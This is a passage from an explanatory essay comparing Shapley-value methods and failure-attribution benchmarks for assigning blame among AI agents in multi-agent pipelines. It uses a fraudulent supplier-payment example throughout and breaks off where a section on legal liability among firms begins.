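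SkillSV's totals range from 0.95 to 1.04 times the gain, while those of leave-one-out range from −10.00 to 4.43 times. The −10.00 is so extreme partly because the gain on ALFWorld was only 0.05. SkillSV's totals match the gain closely largely because the steps along any order add up to the score with the full skill minus the starting score, except where the method stops early. An average over all orders would also match the gain, so the result is evidence against leave-one-out but not against the ordinary Shapley value.

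In a more demanding test, Li and colleagues deleted the lowest-valued parts first and measured the agent's performance on tasks they had not used to calculate the values. Across the four benchmarks, performance held up better with SkillSV's ranking than with leave-one-out, a language model's own ratings or a random order. When an editor used the values to shorten the skills to an average of 69 percent of their original length, scores fell by an average of 1.3 percentage points, and no single benchmark showed a statistically significant change. Li and colleagues did not compare SkillSV with an ordinary Shapley value over all orders, so their results don't show how much of the improvement comes from respecting dependencies and how much from testing each part in many combinations.

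## The case for counting all orders and building the pipeline into the harm function

People who average over all orders also accept that D depends on R. They would put this dependence into the harm function and then count every order equally.

One of their reasons is that the precedence Shapley value depends on where the calculation starts. It starts with three competent substitutes and replaces them with the agents' real conduct in pipeline order. An arbiter could instead start with the real conduct and replace it with the substitutes, again in pipeline order. This gives the same amounts as letting effects join first, with 0.55 for R and only 0.05 for E. Averaging over all six orders gives the same shares from either starting point, because reversing every order produces the same six orders. The average therefore needs no further premise about where to start.

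### The Myerson value

The best-known way to build a graph into the harm function comes from Roger Myerson's *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (1977). Myerson considered players who can cooperate only if they can communicate, either directly or through other members of their coalition. Links without arrowheads show who can communicate with whom. If some members of a coalition cannot reach the others, the coalition splits into connected components, and its worth is the sum of what the components produce separately:

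$$v^g(S)=\sum_{C\in S/g}v(C).$$

Here $g$ is the graph and $S/g$ is the set of components that remain after removing every agent outside $S$ and their links. The Myerson value is the ordinary Shapley value of $v^g$.

If we ignore the direction of its arrows, the supplier payment is the chain R – D – E. The only disconnected coalition is R and E without D. The original table gives this pair a harm of 0.40, and Myerson's formula replaces that with the sum of their individual harms, 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. The other values stay the same.

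Unlike Faigle and Kern, Myerson kept all the orders, including those that conflict with the graph.

| Order of joining | R adds | D adds | E adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, D, E | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| R, E, D | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| D, R, E | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| D, E, R | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| E, R, D | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| E, D, R | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.275 | 0.300 | 0.225 |

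D's share is high because it connects R with E in the two orders where it joins last. The 0.25 dividend that R and E produced as a pair now belongs to all three agents, which raises the three-agent dividend from 0.05 to 0.30. D receives a third of that dividend.

Two conditions determine the Myerson value. Component efficiency requires the members of each component to divide exactly what that component produces. Fairness requires that breaking a link changes what each of the two linked players receives by the same amount.

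The supplier payment shows how these conditions fix the result. With no links, R, D and E answer for 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. If only R and D are linked, they share 0.30, and their amounts rise equally, to 0.175 for R and 0.125 for D. If only D and E are linked, they share 0.25, or 0.125 each. The full chain can be reached from either case. Adding the link between D and E to the first case must raise D's 0.125 and E's 0.05 by the same amount, $y$. Adding the link between R and D to the second must raise R's 0.10 and D's 0.125 equally, and because D again starts at 0.125, that rise is also $y$. The three amounts are therefore 0.10 + $y$, 0.125 + $y$ and 0.05 + $y$, and they must add up to 0.80, so $y$ is 0.175.

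The same incident now has three different agents at the top.

| Rule | R | D | E | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley value | 0.317 | 0.217 | 0.267 | R |
| Precedence Shapley value | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.500 | E |
| Myerson value | 0.275 | 0.300 | 0.225 | D |

All three rules use the same harm table and chain, and each distributes the full 0.80. An arbiter could hold a particular firm most responsible just by choosing the rule.

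The Myerson value, however, is hard to defend for this pipeline. In Myerson's setting, a player's links disappear when it leaves. But when a competent substitute replaces D, the pipeline stays connected, and R and E can still do harm together because E often ignores the substitute's warning. Replacing 0.40 with 0.15 discards that finding. Suppose D had worked perfectly and the money could go astray only if R and E both failed. Under the ordinary Shapley value, R and E would each owe half. Under the Myerson value, all three would owe a third, so D's maker would pay merely because its agent stood between the other two.

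The Myerson value makes more sense when the original figures describe what agents could do together if they could communicate, and the graph shows which of them can. If an investigator has rerun the pipeline without D and found that no payment goes out, the harm function already reflects the broken link.

### Permission from other agents

Games with permission structures, in which a player can contribute only with permission from its superiors, do account for direction. Robert Gilles, Guillermo Owen and René van den Brink introduced them in 1992, the same year as Faigle and Kern's paper. Algaba and van den Brink focus on the conjunctive version, in which a player needs permission from every superior, rather than the disjunctive version, in which permission from one is enough. The worth of a coalition is the worth of its largest subset whose members all have the permission they need. The ordinary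 Shapley value then divides the total among the players by averaging their marginal contributions over all orders.

Under the permission value, each agent in the supplier payment needs permission from everyone upstream of it. R and E together therefore count only as R, with a harm of 0.10, and D and E together have a harm of zero. The permission value depends on only three values from the original table: 0.10 for R, 0.30 for R and D, and 0.80 for all three agents. The precedence Shapley value uses the same three values, but it assigns D's increase of 0.20 to D alone and E's increase of 0.50 to E alone. The permission value splits the 0.20 equally between R and D and the 0.50 equally among all three agents, so R is assigned 0.367, D 0.267 and E 0.167.

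The permission value, like counting only admissible orders, spares an investigator from inventing upstream work, but it raises R's share of the harm from 13 percent to 46 percent. This weakens the argument for counting only admissible orders, because avoiding invented work gives no reason to place most of the loss on E.

The permission value achieves this by weakening the protection for harmless agents. Algaba and van den Brink list five properties that characterise it. The first two are the familiar efficiency and linearity. The third narrows the null player property, so that an agent pays nothing only if it and all its subordinates are harmless. The fourth requires a superior to receive at least as much as its direct subordinates whenever adding players never lowers the total. Under the same condition, the fifth requires a player without whom nothing happens to receive at least as much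 as anyone else.

If R did flawless work and D alone caused a loss of 1, R and D would each be liable for half of it. That could be reasonable if R were a supervising agent that assigned the task to D and approved the result, but it is much harder to justify if R were a retriever with no control over what D did with its work.

The four-task example from Faigle and Kern's paper has the same feature. Task 3 earns nothing there, and the precedence Shapley value gives it nothing. When Algaba and van den Brink treat the same graph as a permission structure, tasks 1 and 2 need task 3's permission, so each of the four tasks receives a quarter.

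### Building causes into the harm function

Myerson values and permission values both adjust a harm function that somebody has already worked out. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, instead use causal knowledge to work out the function in the first place. Their players, like those of Frye and colleagues, are the features a model uses. For a prediction function $f$, a coalition $S$ of features has the value

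$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

The "do" means we set the features in $S$ to their actual values from outside. Features that depend on those in $S$ then change as they would in the real world, while the causes of the features in $S$ stay as they were. The formula averages the model's predictions over the possible values of the remaining features.

Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals only from temperature, at 100 more rentals per degree. Winter days are typically 10 degrees colder than the yearly average, but today is only 4 degrees colder than that average, so the model predicts 400 fewer rentals than usual. If season joins first, it lowers the expected number by 1,000, and temperature then raises it by 600. If temperature joins first, it lowers the number by the full 400, and season adds nothing, because the temperature is already fixed and the model doesn't use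 season directly. Averaging the two orders gives −500 for season and +100 for temperature. Counting only the order in which causes join first would give −1,000 and +600.

Reversing the causal arrow changes the harm function's result, even though both orders still count. Suppose a model predicts hotel bookings from season alone and does not use its second feature, temperature. Setting the temperature by hand does not change the season, so temperature gets no credit. If we only observed a low temperature, we would infer that it was probably winter, and temperature would get credit as a clue. Heskes and colleagues conclude that causal knowledge does not require us to give up symmetry or exclude any orders.

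The supplier-payment table already works this way. When only R acts as it did, competent agents downstream receive the forged number and respond to it, but when only E acts as it did, nothing upstream changes. Every value in the table therefore reflects the pipeline's direction before the averaging begins. Restricting the orders as well would use the same information twice, which needs a separate justification. I think this is a better defence of the ordinary Shapley value than symmetry alone, because it doesn't require us to ignore the pipeline.

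The difference between setting and observing also matters for agents. Suppose R and D run on the same language model and tend to fail on the same days. An investigator who compared past runs where R failed with runs where it didn't would blame R for losses that D's simultaneous failures caused. Replacing R while leaving D unchanged avoids this mistake.

Heskes and colleagues tried their causal Shapley values on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees, and their model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Shapley values that ignored causal links attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, although 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December. Frye and colleagues' asymmetric values gave most of the credit to season. The causal values credited both temperature and season. Heskes and colleagues find this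 explanation the most natural, but they did not test it on users.

Heskes and colleagues also concede that asymmetric values may be preferable when events have a clear order in time, since some psychological research suggests that people then mostly credit or blame the root cause. Agents in a pipeline act in a clear order. For the supplier payment, however, counting only admissible orders moves blame away from R, where the trouble started, so this research gives the precedence Shapley value little support. Heskes and colleagues add that symmetric values are less sensitive to mistakes in the graph, including arrows where there is no influence.

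### Seven trading agents

Myerson's undirected links can hide differences between pipelines. If two retrievers feed one drafter, the undirected graph is a chain with the drafter in the middle, as in R – D – E, although neither retriever receives the other's work. Li and Shan extended the Myerson value to directed graphs in 2020. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites that extension as a basis for DAG-Shapley, its method for dividing credit among language-model agents. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph with arrows and no cycles.

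HiveMind uses seven agents to trade shares. Three analysts study news, price charts and company accounts. Their reports go to three outlook agents, which make the bullish, bearish and neutral cases, and a trader decides what to do. A coalition's value is its Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the variability of its returns.

DAG-Shapley keeps the ordinary Shapley formula and counts all orders of joining, but Xia and colleagues have to run fewer coalitions. A coalition is viable only if it contains the trader and at least one analyst whose work can reach the trader through an outlook agent. There are seven ways to choose at least one of the three analysts and seven ways to choose at least one outlook agent, so 49 of the 128 coalitions are viable. The other 79 get a value of zero without being run.

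The method also reuses outputs. Each of the three analysts runs once (3 model calls), each of the three outlook agents runs once for each of the seven sets of analysts (21), and the trader runs once for each viable coalition (49). That makes 73 calls, compared with 448 if every agent ran afresh in each of the 64 coalitions that contain it. Skipping the non-viable coalitions without reusing outputs would still take 217.

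Reusing outputs is safe only if an agent always gives the same answer to the same input. Xia and colleagues assume this and set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but that setting does not guarantee identical answers. When Jiang and colleagues had a language model score the same answers three times at temperature zero, its verdicts differed for at least one coalition on 22 percent of 206 criteria. If a trading agent varied similarly, its share would depend on which answer DAG-Shapley stored.

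Xia and colleagues report that their shares match those from the full calculation. This supports the shortcut, but not the decision to value every non-viable coalition at zero, which also has a large effect on the shares. If all 49 viable coalitions had the same Sharpe ratio, so that it made no difference which analysts and outlook agents took part, the trader would still get 9/14 of the total, or about 64 percent, and the others about 6 percent each, because no coalition has any value until the trader joins. On a pure chain, only the full coalition is viable, so if an arbiter applied the same rule to the supplier payment, R, D and E would each be assigned a third of the harm, however well or badly each had behaved.

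HiveMind uses the shares to improve its agents. Every five trading days it finds the agent with the lowest share. If that share is below a threshold, a language model studies the agent's good and bad decisions and adds lessons to the agent's instructions. Xia and colleagues tested this on Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia stocks in two three-month periods. Returns were higher than with fixed instructions in all eight comparisons. For Meta in late 2024, for example, they were 13.7 percent instead of 4.4 percent. The comparison shows that rewriting instructions helped, but not that the lowest Shapley value was the right basis for choosing an agent, because no other way of choosing was tested.

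### Reading shares from one recorded run

Jiang and colleagues' Semantic Shapley Value, published in July 2026, uses the text of a single run to work out which agents' contributions supported the result, without rerunning any agents.

The method needs a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. A language model finds the statements in the output that earn points and traces each one back to the earlier statements it rests on. This produces a support graph, which also records which agent performed each step. For every scored statement, the method lists the smallest sets of steps sufficient to produce it, then replaces each step with the agent responsible for it.

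Some of the resulting sets are redundant. If two agents are enough to support a statement, Boolean absorption, a rule of logic, removes any larger set that contains both. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, an agent rewrites a piece of evidence but gets no credit, because the final answer can rest on the original. After absorption, the method calculates the dividends and splits each one equally, as the ordinary Shapley value does.

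A medical example has four agents. An extractor lists a patient's signs and symptoms, and an analyst uses them to make a diagnosis and adjust a drug dose. A second diagnostician reaches the same diagnosis directly from the original record. A prescriber combines the diagnosis and the dose into a prescription. The diagnosis is worth 10 points and the prescription 20.

The extractor and analyst together can support the diagnosis, and so can the second diagnostician alone. The pair and the second diagnostician each have a dividend of 10, and the three together have a dividend of −10 because the diagnosis counts only once. The extractor and analyst therefore get 5 − 3.33 = 1.67 points each, and the second diagnostician gets 10 − 3.33 = 6.67. The prescription also needs the adjusted dose, which only the extractor and analyst can supply. They also supply the diagnosis, so absorption removes the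 second diagnostician, and the extractor, analyst and prescriber get 6.67 points each. In total, the extractor and analyst get 8.33 points each, and the second diagnostician and prescriber get 6.67 each.

Jiang and colleagues prove that their value equals the ordinary Shapley value if the result depends only on which agents take part, the support graph captures everything relevant, and no agent's work hides another's. They tested this on 50 cases from HealthBench, a set of medical questions with scoring rubrics. Three agents answered separate parts of each question, and the system merged their answers. To calculate the ordinary Shapley values for comparison, they scored all seven non-empty coalitions of agents. They excluded criteria that got inconsistent verdicts when scored repeatedly.

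| Method | Rank correlation with ordinary Shapley values | Average error in points | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Shapley Value | 0.814 | 6.61 | 13.7 |
| Removing one agent at a time | 0.575 | 15.08 | 54.8 |
| Asking a language model for the shares | 0.479 | 12.90 | 13.7 |
| Scoring every coalition | 1 | 0 | 95.9 |

The new method took as little compute as asking a model for the shares directly and was far more accurate, though the rank correlation fell to 0.665 with four agents. The agents worked independently, so the test provides little evidence about pipelines in which each agent builds on the previous one's work.

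The Semantic Shapley Value's mistakes are more worrying for harm than for credit. In one case, an answer lost 9 points for not clearly opposing an unproven cannabinoid patch. None of the three agents had opposed it, so the ordinary Shapley value assigned each a 3-point loss. The Semantic Shapley Value assigned all 9 points to the one agent that had called the patch a possible last resort, because the other two had said nothing it could trace. In the supplier payment example, D's missing warning and E's missing check left no text either, so a method that follows statements could easily miss both.

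The links the method finds are usually real. Jiang and colleagues took one link from each of 160 runs, removed the supporting statements and ran the receiving agent again. The supported statement appeared 96 percent of the time with the original text and 2 percent after the removal. Editing the text without changing its meaning had almost no effect. The test does not measure how many links the method misses. When other language models built the support graphs, the agents' rankings stayed similar, although the models often disagreed about individual links.

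In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues compared the shares with the damage each agent could do. They built four workflows (summarising meetings, reasoning about numbers, applying legal rules and giving safe medical advice) and ran 50 cases of each. They then planted errors in one agent's work at a time and measured how far the score fell. The rank correlation between an agent's share and the fall in score averaged 0.868 for medium and strong errors and was 0.612 for weak errors.

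The match did not hold in a chain of five agents. The last two mainly combined and presented the others' findings, so their shares were low, but the score fell sharply when the researchers gave either of them disruptive instructions. In another workflow, the final agent only merged and formatted the work of several specialists. Its share was also very low, yet a small mistake in merging or formatting could ruin the result. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between an agent's contribution and its power over the outcome. For liability, power may matter more. E wrote none of the payment details, but it was the last agent that could have stopped the transfer. Jiang and colleagues recommend their method for diagnosis and warn against treating it as a complete way to hold anyone accountable.

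### Comparison with the safest conduct

Researchers in formal verification, who use mathematics to prove how a system can behave, also divide responsibility over all orders. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) let the agents in a coalition follow their actual strategies, while the other agents do whatever makes the harm least likely.

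In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, which makes a crash certain. The first car has a 20 percent chance of failing to stop when it brakes, and the second has a 60 percent chance. The probability of a crash would have been 0.6 if only the second had braked, 0.2 if only the first had, and 0.12 if both had. The first car's responsibility is therefore half of 0.6 − 0.12 plus half of 1 − 0.2, or 0.64, and the second car's is 0.24. Their responsibility adds up to 0.88 because a 0.12 risk would have remained even if both had braked. The first car bears more responsibility because it gave up a better chance to prevent the crash.

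This reference behaviour is more demanding than a competent substitute, and it causes a problem in a pipeline because the surest way to prevent a fraudulent payment is to refuse every payment. If agents outside the coalition could do that, the supplier would lose money only if R, D and E all acted as they did, and each would again be liable for a third of the loss. An investigator would therefore have to require the substitutes to keep doing useful work.

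Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, had earlier used the ordinary Shapley value for traffic accidents, but worked in the opposite direction, starting with what the vehicles actually did and letting a coalition switch to the safest actions available at a given moment. They applied the method in a driving simulator to three accident scenarios from the US road-safety agency. When all orders are included, starting from the accident or from safe driving gives the same shares if both calculations use the same alternatives.

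*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* also averages over all orders to train teams of language-model agents, but only when the team succeeds. To estimate a coalition's score, it replays the recorded run until the first turn of a missing agent. From there, the remaining agents write new messages, and a fixed baseline replaces the missing one. A failed run scores zero, so its Shapley shares would have to add up to zero. For failures, the proposed method instead locates the first error and favours later messages that try to repair it.

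## The case for finding the decisive agent instead of dividing responsibility

Many researchers who study failed runs of AI agents look for the single step, by a single agent, that turned the run into a failure, rather than dividing the harm among the agents. They call this failure attribution.

Part of their case is that an engineer who wants to prevent the next fraudulent payment needs to know what to change. She can't tell from shares of 40, 27 and 33 percent whether to replace the retriever, rewrite the drafter's instructions or make the executor check names. The claim "the money would have been safe if E had checked the name" points to a specific change, and she can test it by making only that change and running the pipeline again. No single rerun could confirm that R's share is 0.317, because that number is an average of four comparisons.

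Shares can also blur the difference between deciding and carrying out a decision. In Shah's customer-support example, one step decides to issue a fraudulent refund and the next calls the refund tool. If an investigator keeps either step as it happened, the refund goes out. An ordinary Shapley value would therefore split responsibility for the harm between them, although the tool call only carried out the decision.

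### What makes a step decisive

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, and this definition takes account of each agent's job. An early mistake is not decisive as long as a later agent responsible for checking it could still correct it. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier misses it two steps later, the verifier's step is decisive. In the supplier payment, the definition points to E, whose job included checking the instruction.

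Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, use a definition from the 2025 benchmark Who&When that can give the opposite answer. They keep everything before step $t$ as it happened, replace the action at $t$ with a correct one and let the system continue. If the run now succeeds, step $t$ is a decisive error, and the root cause is the earliest such step:

$$t^*=\min\{t:\text{correcting step }t\text{ makes the run succeed}\}.$$

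In the supplier payment, replacing any one agent with a competent substitute would usually prevent the loss, so all three steps qualify as decisive, and R took the earliest one. On the same facts, an arbiter would hold R's maker responsible under this definition and E's maker responsible under the other.

Shah defines the point of commitment as the last point at which a new decision would still have prevented the failure. This coincides with the inevitability definition if the new decision can be any that a competent agent might make, but Shah gives the same agent a second try. Suppose E never checks names. A careful executor would have stopped the transfer, so failure becomes inevitable at E's step. But a second try by E would change nothing, so the point of commitment moves back to D or R, and E avoids being the culprit because it is careless every time.

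On a chain, the inevitability definition is closely related to the precedence Shapley value. Both start by assuming that every agent is competent, then substitute each agent's actual conduct in pipeline order. If the chance of a loss jumps from 0 to 1 at D's step, D is the decisive agent and has the entire precedence share. The two differ when the risk builds gradually, as in the supplier payment. The precedence Shapley value assigns each agent the increase at its step, while a search for one culprit identifies only E.

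### How often the search succeeds

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for finding the agent and step responsible for a failure. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and experts marked one responsible agent and one decisive step in each run. Runs from systems assembled by software have 5 to 10 steps, while runs from systems designed by people have up to 130. The researchers asked language models to find the agent and step by reading each log all at once, reading it step by step, or repeatedly narrowing it to one half. The highest accuracy was 53.5 percent for the agent and 14.2 percent for the step.

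*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, August 2026) has since improved on those numbers, finding the right step in 55.2 percent of runs and the right agent in 71.2 percent on the software-assembled systems. A language model first turns the log into a graph, with arrows showing where one part of the run inherited something faulty from an earlier part. A second model then works backwards from a suspicious point, moving the blame to an earlier step only if it can confirm in the original log that the error came from there. The same model, Opus 5, found the right step in 46.4 percent of runs when it read the raw log.

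The graph method found the right step in 29.3 percent of runs on the human-designed systems. In October, Jin and colleagues reached 33.3 percent with ReCast, which feeds the log to a language model and records the model's internal activity at each step. A smaller network, trained on other failed and successful runs, then ranks the steps by how likely each is to be the root cause.

The table gives the highest step accuracy in these studies for each benchmark.

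| Benchmark | Correct step | Method | Trained on runs from the same benchmark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, software-assembled systems | 55.2% | Adaptive Influence Graphs | No |
| Who&When, human-designed systems | 33.3% | ReCast | No |
| TraceElephant | 33.3% | An agent that can rerun the failed system | No |
| AFTraj-2K | 84.1% | ReCast | Yes |
| Who&When Pro, text runs | 91.4% | ReCast | Yes |

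ReCast's 91.4 percent is weak evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar pipeline. GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step without special training, gets 63.6 percent on Who&When Pro but only 32.0 and 19.0 percent on the two parts of Who&When, so Who&When Pro is an easier test. ReCast also benefits from training on similar runs.

For liability, identifying the agent matters more than identifying the exact step, and it is easier. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained model that identified the right agent in 81.0 percent of runs and the right step in 63.3 percent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 54.3 and 32.7 percent on the same runs. An arbiter who relied on the trained model would still hold the wrong agent responsible about one time in five.

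Accuracy also depends on how complete the records are. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* introduced TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs with complete logs. When the researchers hid the agents' inputs and the system's configuration, accuracy fell from 66 to 54 percent for identifying the agent and from 30 to 17 percent for identifying the step. They also judged that at least 21 percent of the failures in Who&When could not be reliably traced from its logs, which show only what agents produced. An outside investigator may face the same problem if several firms each keep part of a pipeline's records.

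Some failures, however, have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied single agents doing customer service for airlines and shops. They replayed 596 failed runs and looked for an action after which the customer's goal could no longer be achieved. Only 66 (11.1 percent) had one. In the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded. Across the agents and benchmarks they examined, the share of failures with a verifiable decisive step ranged from 0 to 87.4 percent.

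Their benchmark labels the step where the agent gave up as the decisive one in such cases. Always naming the last step was therefore right 67, 88 and 96 percent of the time in three of their test sets, more often than any method that read the runs. A shortcut this simple does not explain the recent results on Who&When. Always naming the first step is right in 16 percent of its software-assembled runs. Always naming the last step is right in 12 percent of its human-designed runs, which is still higher than the best original result on those runs, 8.8 percent.

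### Rerunning one step at a time

Shah's Causal Agent Replay, published in June 2026, tests possible culprits by experiment instead of asking a model to read the log. It represents a run as

$$\tau=[s_0,(a_1,o_1),(a_2,o_2),\ldots,(a_n,o_n),y].$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $a_k$ is the agent's action at step $k$, $o_k$ is the result that a tool returns, and $y$ is a score for the outcome. The language model samples each action with probabilities that depend on everything the agent has seen so far. This makes the run a causal model, in which an investigator can change one variable and let all the later ones change in response.

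Shah allows an investigator to make five kinds of change: resample an action, force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the agent's history, or switch to another model from some step onwards. The search for the decisive step uses only resampling. For each step, the investigator keeps the earlier steps as they happened, resamples that step and lets the agent continue to the end. Repeating this many times shows how much resampling the step lowers the chance of a bad outcome.

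Redrawing one step also redraws every later step. Suppose the support agent would grant the fraudulent refund in only 20 of 100 fresh attempts. Redrawing the refund decision lowers the rate of bad outcomes from 100 to 20 percent. Redrawing the harmless order lookup before it has the same effect, because the agent then makes the refund decision afresh as well, so we cannot distinguish the two steps by the size of the effect.

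Shah solves this with the point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. Redrawing the call to the refund tool changes nothing because the agent has already decided, so the latest step with an effect is the decision. The rule also selected the correct step in a simulated three-step run where Shah had made the middle step decisive.

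The rule sets no minimum size for the effect. Suppose a redrawn tool call fails one time in a hundred for an unrelated reason, and the failure prevents the refund. Twenty repetitions would probably miss this, but many thousands would detect it, and the rule would then select the tool call. In a dispute, which step counts as decisive could therefore depend on how many repetitions the investigator can run. Hosted models may also respond differently to the same input, so Shah reports how often the replayed actions match the originals.

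In Shah's planted failure, which needed two steps to go wrong, the effects of the individual steps add up to far more than the total effect, and more repetitions cannot fix this. The total effect of 0.91 is consistent with a chance $q$ of 0.3 that a redrawn step goes wrong again, since $1-q^2=0.91$. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, which lowers the chance of a bad outcome from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second step lowers it to 0.3, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61.

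The point-of-commitment rule would select only the second step, although the failure needed both. A Shapley calculation gives the two steps equal shares. Keeping either step as it happened adds 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 if it joins first and 1 − 0.3 = 0.70 if it joins second. The average is 0.455, close to Shah's estimates of 0.44 and 0.45. Causal Agent Replay includes both methods for this reason.

### Failures with several defensible answers

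Researchers who build these benchmarks have also challenged the idea of one correct culprit. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experienced AI engineers to examine 289 failed runs and mark every step they thought had led to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one engineer, only 16.2 percent were marked by all three, 27.8 percent by two, and 56.1 percent by just one.

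The engineers sometimes disagreed because they had different ideas of what the agents should have done. In one example, an analyst expects the agents to search the web first and so considers it a mistake to start by writing code, while another analyst considers that acceptable.

In and colleagues built their benchmark, MP-Bench, around this disagreement. It ranks the steps in each run by how many engineers marked them, then measures how well a language model reproduces the ranking. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on software-assembled systems and 0.44 on human-designed ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random guessing. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. The ranking helps engineers decide what to inspect first, but it does not divide responsibility. If two of the three engineers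 mark D's step, D's maker does not necessarily owe two thirds of the loss.

Experts agree much more closely in some other benchmarks. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) labels the critical error in 486 failed runs. Agreement was 0.91 for customer-service tasks and 0.67 for longer programming tasks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Before the experts discussed difficult cases, agreement for TraceElephant was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a similar scale.

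The experts were asked different questions, which explains part of the difference. In and colleagues let their experts mark any number of steps and gave them no standard for a correct approach, while the other two benchmarks asked for one decisive step. Clear duties probably help as well. If the company's contracts state that the executor must match the name to the account, experts have less room to disagree about whether E made a mistake.

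Some other benchmarks have moved away from a single answer. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers, and *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels every step that contributed to a failure. It also excludes runs that failed only because a search service kept timing out. This exclusion makes sense for testing whether a method can find an agent's mistake, but an arbiter cannot assume that every loss was caused by an agent.

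### Using shares to find the culprit

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, combine the two approaches by calculating Shapley values and then using them to pick one agent. They first build a dependency graph from the log and reverse its arrows, so that the method can trace a failure back towards its source. They then score each agent $j$ by

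$$BS_j=\hat\phi_j\times(Y_j^{\text{cf}}-Y^{\text{original}})\times I.$$

The first term, $\hat\phi_j$, is the agent's estimated Shapley value, which measures its importance to the system. The second is how much better the result would have been if the agent had performed normally. The last is 1 if the simulated result meets a threshold for success and 0 otherwise. An agent scores highly only if it is important to the system and correcting it would have made the run succeed.

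Ma and colleagues describe the reversed arrows as pointing from causes to effects, but their own example contradicts this. When an upstream agent passes on bad data and a downstream agent then fails, causation runs in the same direction as the data. Reversing the arrows makes sense as a way to search backwards, but the reversed arrows don't show the direction of causation.

One approach uses causal discovery, a family of statistical methods for inferring cause and effect from recorded data, to find the decisive step. It tests which steps remain related after accounting for shared conditions, such as task difficulty. It then estimates how strongly each step affected the outcome and simulates correcting the leading candidates for the decisive step.

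On Who&When, the combined method found the right step in 36.2 percent of software-assembled runs and 18.2 percent of human-designed ones. The Shapley values clearly helped on the software-assembled runs, where leaving them out reduced step accuracy to 24.5 percent and agent accuracy from 48.5 to 42.1 percent. But a language model simply given the whole log had named the right agent slightly more often, in 54.3 percent of those runs, and the graph method of Bakish and colleagues has since achieved much better results without Shapley values.

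Ma and colleagues also tested whether their diagnoses were useful by having a language model revise the faulty instruction their method identified in each of 50 failed runs. In one case, the model changed a vague search for Oscar-winning films into a search for the 2023 winners. The success rate rose from 15.4 to 37.8 percent, compared with 18.3 percent after random changes. This supports the practical case for naming one step, but it does not show that the agent responsible for that step should bear the whole loss, because correcting a different step might have rescued the same run.

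### Harm that needed several failures

The two definitions of the decisive agent disagree whenever the harm requires every agent to fail. If the supplier loses the money only when R, D and E all fail, the earliest-correction definition selects R because it acted first, and the inevitability definition selects E because it acted last. All three failures were equally necessary, so both choices depend only on the order in which the agents acted.

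Shah accepts this limit of examining one step at a time. In a two-step failure, each step looks fully responsible if the other stays bad, but much less important if the investigator redraws the other as well. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey on multi-agent systems, likewise treats failures with several causes separately from those with a single point of failure.

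One possible compromise is to look for a group of causes instead of a single one. In the simulated payment system described earlier, Sharma searched for the smallest set of lost or late messages whose repair would remove the loss. The search averaged 2.3 reruns per incident, compared with 280.1 for a full Shapley calculation. Repairing those messages recovered all of the avoidable loss, while repairing only the best single message recovered 82.4 percent.

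The smallest set is a good guide to repairs but a poor list of who contributed. It contains every cause when harm is overdetermined, because all of them need repair, but only one when the causes are jointly necessary, because repairing any one prevents the harm. In one of Sharma's cases, a merchant lost $28 because one message went missing and another arrived out of order, and neither fault would have caused the loss alone. An engineer can repair whichever fault is cheaper to fix. If different firms were responsible for the two messages, an arbiter would have no basis in the search for charging one rather than the other, while the Shapley calculation assigns $14 to each message.

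## The case for dividing liability among firms by legal rules

An AI agent cannot pay damages, so the company that lost the €100,000 has to recover it from people or firms. The obvious candidates are the makers of R, D and E, but the suppliers of their language models or a firm that joined the agents together might also be liable. Lawyers start with these parties, and they want the division to reflect causal contribution as well as who was careless, who controlled the part that failed, what the parties agreed in their contracts and who can pay.

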